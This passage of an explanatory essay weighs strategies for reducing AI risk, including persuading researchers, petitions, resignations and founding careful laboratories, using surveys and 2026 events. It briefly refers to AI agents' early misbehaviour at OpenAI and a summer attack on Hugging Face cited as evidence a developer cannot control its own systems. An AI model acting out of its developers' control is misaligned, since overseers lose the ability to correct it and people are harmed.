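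Among companies, Safe Superintelligence came closest to the original plan. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with two partners. They announced that a safe superintelligence would be their first product and that their small team would do nothing else until then, free of the pressure to sell things along the way. By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure about keeping everything back, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now saw more value in releasing powerful AI gradually, so that people could see what it was like and prepare for it.

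## Convincing and teaching other AI researchers

A group that cannot expect to build superintelligence first can try to make the eventual builder more careful. Persuading researchers costs much less than running a laboratory, and it does not require the world to trust the group with a superintelligence. The effect of persuasion depends on how many researchers change their minds and what they can then do differently.

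### The 2011 estimate

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* contains a simple model of the value of persuading researchers to take safety seriously. In it, one researcher, drawn at random from the whole field, has the insight that makes AGI possible, and humanity survives if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. Each researcher persuaded therefore raises the odds that the decisive one is careful.

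The post's writer sorted researchers by how hard they were to convince. A few blog posts had already convinced some. Others would not change their minds unless a worried friend spent years persuading them. Many in between might be convinced if the journals they read published many good safety papers by many different people. Those papers did not exist yet, and the writer wanted donors to fund them.

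The estimate uses three guesses: AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, 100 good papers would win over 30% of researchers, and each paper costs $100,000. Together the papers would cost $10 million and lower the risk by 0.1 × 0.3, or three percentage points, which is 3 in a billion per dollar.

The post multiplies this by the 7 billion people then alive and gets a little over two lives saved per dollar. The correct product is 21 (3 × 10⁻⁹ × 7 × 10⁹), about ten times higher, so on the post's own assumptions saving a life costs about five cents. Even the smaller figure made the writer suspicious, but they thought persuasion would remain an extraordinary bargain unless somebody found a further reason to cut the estimate a thousandfold.

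One commenter pointed out that the post gave no argument for the 10% and asked why the risk shouldn't be 0.000001%. At that risk, the same $10 million would save 21 lives at nearly $480,000 each, and the commenter would rather build wells in Africa. The estimate of lives saved is proportional to the risk, so anyone who thinks the risk is tiny has no reason to consider it further.

### Correcting the estimate

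Other commenters accepted the risk but criticised the model. Yudkowsky wrote that if convincing the right researcher were enough, he would put nearly all his effort into publicity and academia. But he expected that most researchers who were convinced could only give up their work, and the next in line would carry on. He compared this to dealing through a deck of cards in which the ace of spades, a catastrophe, eventually turns up unless the people working on the ace of hearts, a safe AI, finish first.

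Shulman pointed out that competition favours the reckless, which counts against assuming a random draw. He also called it "fairly heroic" to assume that a researcher who cares about safety always succeeds in making a safe AI.

These corrections could cut the chance that a safe AI comes first from 30% in the original model to about 2%. Suppose that the 100 papers persuade 30% of researchers, who then work at half speed because they take precautions. The chance that one of them has the insight first is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.7), or about 18%. Suppose also that only one in ten of the persuaded researchers can build a safe AI, and that the other nine give up when their turn comes. Each turn then has a 1.8% chance of ending in a safe AI, an 82% chance of ending in a catastrophe, and a 16% chance of passing to somebody else. The chance that a safe AI comes first is therefore 1.8/(1.8 + 82), or about 2%.

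The counter-reply was that persuaded academics would work on the problem as well as hesitate before building something. Universities employ far more clever people than the Singularity Institute could ever hire, and already have ways to pay them to study whatever they find interesting. If this larger effort raised the share of converts able to build a safe AI from one in ten to three in ten, the chance of a safe AI would rise to about 6%.

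The table adds the corrections one at a time. The last row uses a commenter's guesses. The commenter divided the post's result by 10 because someone else might have the same insight before the careful researcher could use it, and by another 30 because most converts would not be careful in the right way.

| What the converts do | Chance that they prevent a catastrophe | Lives saved per dollar |
|---|---|---|
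| Work at full speed and always succeed, as in the post | 30% | 21 |
| Work at half speed and always succeed | 18% | 12 |
| Work at half speed, with one in ten able to build a safe AI | 2.1% | 1.5 |
| Work at half speed, with three in ten able to build a safe AI | 6.0% | 4.2 |
| The commenter's penalties of 10 and 30 | 0.1% | 0.07 |

Even the lowest figure implies a cost of about $14 per life saved, which is still good value. However, the table rests on the optimistic assumption that converts who can't build a safe AI know they can't and give up. A convert who wrongly believed a design was safe would still cause the catastrophe.

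The table also leaves out the most useful thing converts might do, which is to find methods that unconverted researchers will use too. If the converts' work made every project's AI a fiftieth less dangerous, the risk would fall from 10% to 9.8%. That equals the gain from persuasion when only one convert in ten can build a safe AI.

The weakest guess is that 100 papers would persuade 30% of a profession. Someone in the discussion asked for a historical case in which paying for papers had changed a discipline's mind, and the only example anyone offered was the tobacco industry, which had funded research to spread doubt about the harm of smoking. The commenter who proposed the two penalties sensibly concluded that a simple model by very smart people can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

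### Building a field

Another commenter could imagine ten papers with the message "AGI is dangerous, please be careful", but no more than that. The reply was that most of the papers should treat safety indirectly, for example by analysing whether a way of giving an AI goals stays stable, or how to test an AI on a fake network. Readers would learn that safety matters by seeing that it has interesting problems.

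Producing such papers took longer than the Institute hoped. A participant who reported on its 2010 research drive admitted to "substantial planning fallacy" about how easily skilled people would make progress. A conference that had accepted one paper was cancelled, and an outside author never delivered another paper. But the message had reached part of the profession. A sceptic complained that the Institute's claims had not attracted any academic interest, then withdrew the complaint after learning that *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading textbook, discussed the danger.

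A field of safety research also gives worried developers someone to ask. A defender of the 2011 post thought that being careful meant handing the project to safety experts, who would apply whatever research existed by then. But there were few such experts and little research. OpenAI's failure to act on its agents' early misbehaviour shows why developers need to be taught as well as persuaded.

By July 2026 Google had a vice president for AI safety and alignment, OpenAI a head of safety, and Meta a director of alignment and risk. Anthropic had separate leads for alignment, for interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and for stress-testing its alignment methods. These titles come from *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), which copies the names on a petition by AI company staff. Safety is now a career at the companies most likely to build AGI,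 which is much more than 100 papers could have achieved. Persuasion is not the only cause, because companies also need such people to make their products behave.

AI safety specialists still see making other researchers more cautious as one of their main tasks. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked how their community might prevent a catastrophe. The most common answers were technical solutions, a safety mindset throughout AI research, sensible regulation and a more basic science of AI. Asked about past mistakes, they mentioned relying too much on theoretical arguments, keeping to themselves, and putting people off with strange or extreme views. Everyone interviewed already took the risk seriously to some degree, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several of the criticisms were aimed at MIRI.

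### What AI researchers believe

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 of them, collected in 2023. The latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026), used answers from December 2024. It asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the results, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%, because a minority gave much higher figures. A quarter of the researchers put the chance at 25% or more.

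The hope in the 2011 post was to win over 30% of researchers, and belief in the danger has since spread about that far. The race has not slowed, as Yudkowsky and Shulman predicted, although believing in a risk falls short of the careful work the post was meant to encourage.

Researchers who accept the danger also disagree about what to do. In the same survey, 72% wanted more safety research. When asked what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. The share in favour of much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%. More of them worried about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with the wrong goals (46%). In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Portfolio notes that someone can take an extreme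 risk seriously and still worry more about other things from day to day.

All these figures call for caution. About 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied, and its staff think the survey under-represents people at frontier companies, who publish less than they used to. The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. The researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the automation of every occupation at 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found a similar gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 answers.

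More recent polls are smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, after a summer of incidents, and almost 40% wanted companies to slow the most advanced systems (Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*). About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what is apparently the same poll and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. With so few respondents, chance alone could shift any of these percentages by about ten points.

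For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at frontier companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The company researchers may know more, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to work at those companies.

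### What changes people's minds

Public events mostly reach people who already agree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that used a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question. Before anyone spoke, the audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in the 2023 survey.

Statements by respected figures may have more influence. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration made the worry respectable but proposed no specific action. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists similar warnings from the field's leaders. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance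 of a catastrophe at 20%, and Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10% to 25%.

Events seem to have persuaded some experts more than arguments had. The summer's incidents, especially the attack on Hugging Face, came shortly before more than a thousand AI workers signed their petition. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. But these people already knew from years of research how to interpret such incidents.

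### The workers' petition

The petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. It states that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI progress across all the leading developers, and asks the American government to support an international effort to create them. It does not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and found that they wanted the option of a slowdown but not a pause.

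akrolsmir's copy of the petition had 1,134 signatures at the end of the first day, including 533 from Anthropic staff, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, which addresses a 2011 commenter's objection that it was a mistake to target engineers because managers and directors would decide what the AI was for.

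Support from company leaders also makes the petition weaker evidence of its signers' conviction. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee takes little risk by signing a text that the company helped to write, and the petition obliges nobody to work differently. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some of them expected to face consequences for signing. The signers also claimed that no company can slow down alone, which is damaging for their employers to admit. Pachocki went further in a blog post that Axios quoted in September, saying he believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

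### Resigning in protest

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees on the list, was a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026).

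Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts genuine, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on his interview with the Wall Street Journal. But he thought no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on.

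His warning cost him more than a signature would have. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he gave up a stake in a company that was about to go public. He kept his OpenAI shares.

Others had left before Coxon, including Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safety at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril" (Müller, 2026, *The world is in peril*). Coxon's departure stood out because of how people who stayed reacted. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) collected insiders' estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade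 above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown. These estimates come from people who chose to speak, and they are well above the median for the profession.

Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to resignations. Anthropic could hire another pretraining researcher. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon accepted that his leaving would not slow the race by itself. A worried person who quits also stops influencing colleagues from within. Whatever Coxon achieved came from the publicity. Four days later Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him within hours. TheWrap thought that remarks by Coxon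 and his former colleagues had probably spurred Amodei, but Amodei's essay gave other reasons.

### Refusing unsafe work

Researchers could also stay in the profession and refuse dangerous projects. A participant proposed this in *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a 2012 discussion held after the start-up Vicarious raised $15 million to work towards AGI. The discussion opened with a scenario in which the deal would set off $450 million of similar investment over ten years, paying for about 1,500 person-years of basic AGI research.

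The proposal started from the observation that programmers able to build an AGI were in such demand that they could turn down an unsafe project and easily find other work. Managers often show employees only a small part of a project, so a confidential hotline could advise programmers on whether it was unsafe. A website could let them declare anonymously that they were ready to strike, so that nobody had to go first, and a union could demand that outsiders inspect the project.

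The proposer's estimate that half of American programmers might already know about the danger was poorly supported. It compared 10 million visits to the forum LessWrong with the country's fewer than 1.5 million programmers, but one person can visit many times, and the site had only about 13,000 registered users. A larger difficulty, which Shulman had raised in 2011, is that unless almost everybody refuses, the employer hires those who don't and the work is only modestly delayed. Refusal works best when few people have the necessary skill and most of them agree to refuse, which was truer of a small field in 2012 than of companies with thousands of staff.

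AI is weakening this kind of pressure. According to Nolan, Anthropic published research in June 2026 indicating that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code in its own software. A strike by people whose work a model can do would hurt the company less each year, so workers who plan to use this power have a reason to use it early.

*Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. This falls far short of a strike, but the hotline and outside inspectors of 2012 no longer look far-fetched. Amodei's September proposal included independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

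The 2012 discussion also rejected sabotage, because it would drive projects into secrecy, could never reach every project in the world, and might lead the public to regard everyone who warned about AI as a terrorist. Nobody would know in advance which of many ambitious projects was the dangerous one.

### Whether warnings speed up the race

Warning people that AI could end civilisation also tells them how powerful it may become. In the 2011 discussion, one commenter worried that pointing at machine intelligence and shouting "DANGER!" and "WEAPON!" would only attract the military. Another thought the rest of the field saw the Institute as a secretive competitor, because it told people that rival projects would kill everyone while planning to build its own AI.

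The early history gives this charge some support. Yudkowsky had introduced Peter Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel also helped finance Vicarious through his firm, Founders Fund. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly out of fear of what others would build. Some of the experts McLean interviewed named support for the leading AGI companies, and the racing that resulted, among their community's mistakes.

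It is much harder to show that warnings brought in companies that would otherwise have stayed out. Investors who discussed Vicarious in 2012 already predicted a company worth two trillion dollars, mostly without considering safety. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, largely on computing for AI, and a firm with that budget does not need a safety campaign to learn that AI is powerful. Warnings probably had the most influence on entry in the 2000s and early 2010s, when few people believed that AGI was possible.

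A related accusation is that companies use talk of danger to sell their products. Sceptics told the Associated Press that such talk makes AI seem all-powerful. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted by TheWrap, said that public investors in Anthropic are paying for its safety credibility, and that Amodei's essay "reinforces the asset". A company can profit from a true warning, so the motive does not settle whether the danger is real. Coxon's warning is harder to explain this way because he gave up his Anthropic shares before making it.

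A warning's emphasis probably matters more than its volume. Saying that superintelligence will be both decisive and uncontrollable makes both the winner's advantage and the cost of losing control seem larger. These have opposite effects in Roussel and colleagues' model, and listeners may remember only one of them. Trump, for example, remarked that whoever wins AI wins, while dismissing the danger by saying that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". Evidence that a developer cannot control its own systems, such as the record of the July attack, gives a rival much less to envy.

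## Starting a leading laboratory because others are careless

Some people who believed the warnings about AI founded companies to build it more carefully. Their laboratories have to stay among the leaders, where they can study the strongest models and influence the other companies building them. This plan is less ambitious than the Singularity Institute's was, because it does not require finishing first or controlling what happens afterwards. Amodei writes that Anthropic's strategy does not mean rushing to build a safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one.

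### The "better us than them" argument

The usual short form of the case is "better us than them", and it has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not the careful group takes part.
2. The result will be better if careful people are among the leading developers.
3. The most useful safety research requires access to the strongest models.
4. A new laboratory does little to bring dangerous AI closer.

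Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, quotes Anthropic's case for this strategy, which the company calls "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

It is plausible that powerful AI is coming anyway, since several companies and at least two countries can afford to build it. But that doesn't settle when it will arrive, and a few extra years would help safety researchers even if its arrival were certain. Every able researcher who joins the race because they believe nobody can stop it also makes it a little harder to stop.

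The second premise needs more than good conduct by the new laboratory. In the earlier example of five projects with a 10% risk each, a sixth with a risk of only 1% raised the total unless it made the others safer. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company described what it could contribute in three different situations:

- If alignment is easy, existing methods are nearly good enough, and the company concedes that its own work matters much less.
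- If alignment is hard but possible, its main task is to find safe ways of training powerful AI and spread them.
- If alignment is practically impossible, its task is to prove that safety methods fail and raise the alarm, so that the world can prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

The argument for starting such a laboratory is strongest in the middle case. In the worst case, the laboratory would have to stop its own work and persuade its rivals to do the same. Anthropic warns that the worst case may look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would discover this and then act on it.

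Anthropic gives several reasons why safety researchers need the strongest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a judge, work only on large models. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, the company expects that researchers could prove it only by working with large models. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority", subject to strict safety limits. On this view, the company could lose most of its chance to help if a training run failed or it missed a change of method.

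But researchers can have access to a model without owning it. Outside investigators studied the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI, and anyone can run open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic's founders already had access to the strongest models at OpenAI, where they led the training of GPT-3. According to Frazier, Amodei left because he feared that OpenAI did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. Control over how a company uses its models is a better reason to found a laboratory than access to them, but only if the founders can keep that control once they have investors and customers.

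### How each laboratory answered the last

The founders of DeepMind, the first of these laboratories, knew the argument that AI could be dangerous well. One of them, Shane Legg, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's success alarmed people outside the company.

Emails that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman show that OpenAI was a direct response to Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk feared concentrated power at least as much as an accident. Tom's Hardware quotes a 2016 email in which he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and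 that a DeepMind victory would be bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Altman planned for a foundation to own the technology and for safety to be "a first-class requirement". In the emails that OpenAI published, he also proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The laboratory would share its work widely so that no single company controlled AI. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that this openness might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped recruitment. Two years later OpenAI promised to stop competing, under certain conditions, with a careful project that was about to build AGI first.

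The need for money changed OpenAI's plan before the approach of AGI did. Before the launch, Musk advised announcing $1 billion of funding because $100 million would look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He later insisted that OpenAI needed "billions" to be relevant and backed its plans to become a for-profit business, according to emails that OpenAI released when he sued it (Fortune (2024)). By then he had founded a competitor, xAI. OpenAI chose those emails to defend itself, but the larger set from the court case also shows how much both sides worried about Google's budget.

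Anthropic began when Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues in late 2020. Many OpenAI employees took this as a rebuke to Altman, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Inside Retail. Sutskever stayed but came to similar conclusions. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI turned towards products and revenue, which reportedly left his team with fewer resources to study the risks of advanced AI (JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*). He fell out with Altman, nearly succeeded in removing him in 2023, and founded Safe Superintelligence the next year.

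Each new laboratory added to the number of competitors. The best chance to reverse this came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and its directors briefly spoke to Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended merging rivals as one remedy for a dangerous race. But the board soon moved on to other ideas, the proposal infuriated many OpenAI employees, and Altman was back within days.

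By late 2026 most of these laboratories had become very large businesses. DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and builds its Gemini models. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, and was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in September that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to interrupt training (Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*). Musk had helped to found OpenAI because he feared Google, but his own company, xAI, received an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, well below OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

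Anthropic's sale of shares valued it at around $1.5 trillion and raised more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google and Microsoft (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). Safe Superintelligence remained small, with more than 50 employees and $7 billion from investors. One investor said in August 2026 that the company's first model would appear within days, and others were reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product (Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*).

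### Whether the newcomers sped up the race

The launch of ChatGPT is the clearest test of whether a careful newcomer can speed up its rivals. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI was working on similar projects and at one point considered launching an assistant in March 2023 alongside GPT-4, its next large model. Four people familiar with the events told Reuters that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Altman in mid-November 2022. He ordered staff to produce a competing product as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

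If this account is right, a rumour that Claude existed was enough to speed up the race, despite Anthropic's restraint. The public would also have got a chatbot about three and a half months earlier than the date OpenAI had been considering. ChatGPT drew millions of users and upset the product plans of the largest technology companies.

Forbes gave a different explanation in February 2023, quoted in Willison (2025). It reported that Altman and his colleagues had shelved ChatGPT in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised tools, then revived it in November because those tools had not caught on inside the company and other AI products, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, were taking off. Brockman told Forbes that nobody at OpenAI had been "that enamored" of ChatGPT.

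Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may already have been returning to the idea when a rumour about a rival led it to set a deadline. Each account also has a weakness. Forbes relied at least partly on OpenAI's own leaders, who had little reason to credit a competitor. Reuters' sources spoke anonymously more than three years later, when each company was hurrying to sell shares before the other. In both accounts, OpenAI already had the model and an interface for it, so Anthropic brought the launch forward by months at most.

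The rivalry has since affected what both companies work on. In late 2024 Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, pulled ahead, and OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. In February 2026 OpenAI released a new Codex model less than an hour after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 (Tech Brew (2026)). Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena compares AI models, told Reuters that people now expect a release from one company to prompt a release from the other.

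People who worried about safety had also sped up AI before Anthropic existed. In 2019 several of its future founders worked out scaling laws, which show that AI systems improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. The results helped justify GPT-3, and developers have been building larger models ever since. This is evidence about careful people doing frontier research anywhere, so it would count equally against a proposal that they stay at OpenAI and improve it from within.

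New laboratories also raise researchers' pay. The day after OpenAI opened, it raised everyone's salary by $100,000 because it had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers. In summer 2025 rivals offered Anthropic employees between $100 million and $500 million, and most of them refused (DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*). Amodei said Anthropic had lost two people to Meta. Pay like this attracts talented people to AI from other fields. But a careful laboratory can also hire some of the best researchers who would otherwise have joined less careful ones.

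The effect on investment is harder to judge. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026, before it sold shares to the public. If it had never existed, some of that money would have gone to OpenAI or Google, or to businesses outside AI, and nobody knows in what proportions. Alphabet's spending plans suggest that a costly race would have happened anyway, but it might have been slower if Google had faced one strong rival instead of two.

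There is a good case that Anthropic did little to speed up the field in its first years. It generally did not publish research that would make AI more capable, and it released Claude only after the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. It then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, and a follower that keeps its methods private puts less pressure on a leader than an equal does. This defence has weakened since late 2025, because Anthropic now makes some of the best models in the world and its rivals have to respond to them.

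Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. He answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy as a whole. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can influence its rivals from second place. If so, this influence is a reason to be near the front, but it does not justify every attempt to lead.

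The harm from speeding up the race depends on how useful the lost time would have been. With the five projects at a 10% risk each and the newcomer at 1%, the newcomer must lower each rival's risk by about 0.2 percentage points to leave the total unchanged, even if it doesn't speed up the race. Suppose each year of lost preparation adds one point to each rival's risk. The newcomer must then lower each rival's risk by about half a point if it brings powerful AI forward by four months, or by about 2.2 points if it does so by two years. These figures are invented, but they show that a laboratory with useful safety methods can offset the harm of speeding up the race by a few months and might not be able to offset the harm of speeding it up by a few years.

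### Competition and caution

People who agree on these facts can still judge the same laboratory in opposite ways. Holden Karnofsky explained why in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog, Cold Takes, written years before he joined Anthropic. The post contrasts two views of AI that can automate scientific and technological progress.

People who take the competition view think it matters most who builds such an AI, because the people and governments in the lead will make the decisions that shape everything afterwards. They may want to speed up a laboratory whose leaders seem wise. People who take the caution view think it matters most how and when such an AI is built. They believe haste makes the worst outcomes more likely, namely a misaligned AI and a world in which rival powers use very advanced technology to outrun or attack each other. They therefore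 want to build trust between rivals, discourage heavy investment in AI, and persuade every laboratory to think hard before it publishes its research or scales it up.

Karnofsky did not grade particular companies in the post. The table applies his two views to Anthropic's record.

| What Anthropic did | Competition view | Caution view |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the first Claude private in 2022 | A sacrifice, because a company it trusted less won the public first | Right, though the rumour of it may have hurried OpenAI |
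| Caught up with OpenAI | A success, because careful people gained influence | A danger, because a closer race leaves less time for safety |
| Raised more than $107 billion in November 2026 | Necessary to stay at the front | More money for a race that should slow down |
| Published safety methods | Good, if rivals cannot use them to overtake | Good, because every project becomes safer |

Karnofsky gave weight to both views but feared that people would overrate competition. People get excited more easily about helping the good side win than about avoiding a mistake that would hurt everyone. They also tend to be too confident about who the good side is, and speeding up a favoured company can be exciting and very profitable. In a later Cold Takes post, he imagined a worried person trying to explain AI to a friend. The friend grasps that AI could be immensely powerful, misses the harder point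 about losing control of it, and rushes off to make sure the right people build it first.

OpenAI's founders fit this story only partly. They understood that AI could be dangerous and wrote safety into their first plans, but they still focused on who would build it. Altman hoped that spreading AI widely would protect people, and Musk's emails dwell on the danger of DeepMind winning. A fear of concentrated power can be reasonable, but it justifies different actions from a fear that every available design is unsafe, because an unsafe design would be equally dangerous in the hands of Google or OpenAI.

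The two views differ mainly over how hard alignment is. If it is easy, the first developer to finish will probably have an AI that does what they want, so it matters a great deal who that developer is. If it is very hard, even well-meaning developers are likely to fail, and having more time matters more than who finishes first. Karnofsky cited an informal survey of about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Their estimates of the chance that misaligned AI would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%, with answers almost everywhere in between. He listed starting a new AI laboratory among the actions whose long-run effect is often very hard to judge.

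He also allowed that someone who favours caution might want one country to hurry now, so that it could gain a clear lead and then take its time. The same idea could justify starting a leading laboratory. It works only if the lead becomes large enough and the leader eventually slows down. In late 2026 no American company had such a lead over the others.

### Revenue and shareholders

Founders who start out cautious may change once their laboratory depends on sales. In notes on Anthropic's 2023 statement, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that it hardly discussed anyone's incentives. He expected the founders, funders, employees and former employees to face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and thought that a company claiming it would resist those incentives should explain the claim at length.

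OpenAI's history supports his point, since its safety researchers reportedly lost resources when its products succeeded. Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid the problem by selling nothing, but investors who have contributed billions of dollars still want results. A laboratory that stays small enough to ignore investors cannot easily buy the computing power to remain at the frontier.

Anthropic hopes to limit this pressure through its public benefit status, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' majority of the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the directors must weigh profit against both the interests of people the company affects and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees should have no financial interest in the company.

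Critics find this arrangement too dependent on the founders. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the 318-page prospectus, while public shareholders have no say in how the company is run. Anthropic declined to answer the columnist, citing legal limits on what companies may say before a share sale. Anthropic's defenders could reply that shareholders with no say cannot force it to put profit before safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* raises the more serious problem that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary good governance than to judging AI safety.

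The people in control also have a great deal of money at stake. The seven founders own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the price of the share sale. The voting rules protect them from outside investors, but a long pause would still hurt their wealth, their employees' shares and the company's ability to pay its bills. Much of Anthropic's income depends on how heavily customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed. The company warns investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and at greater risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

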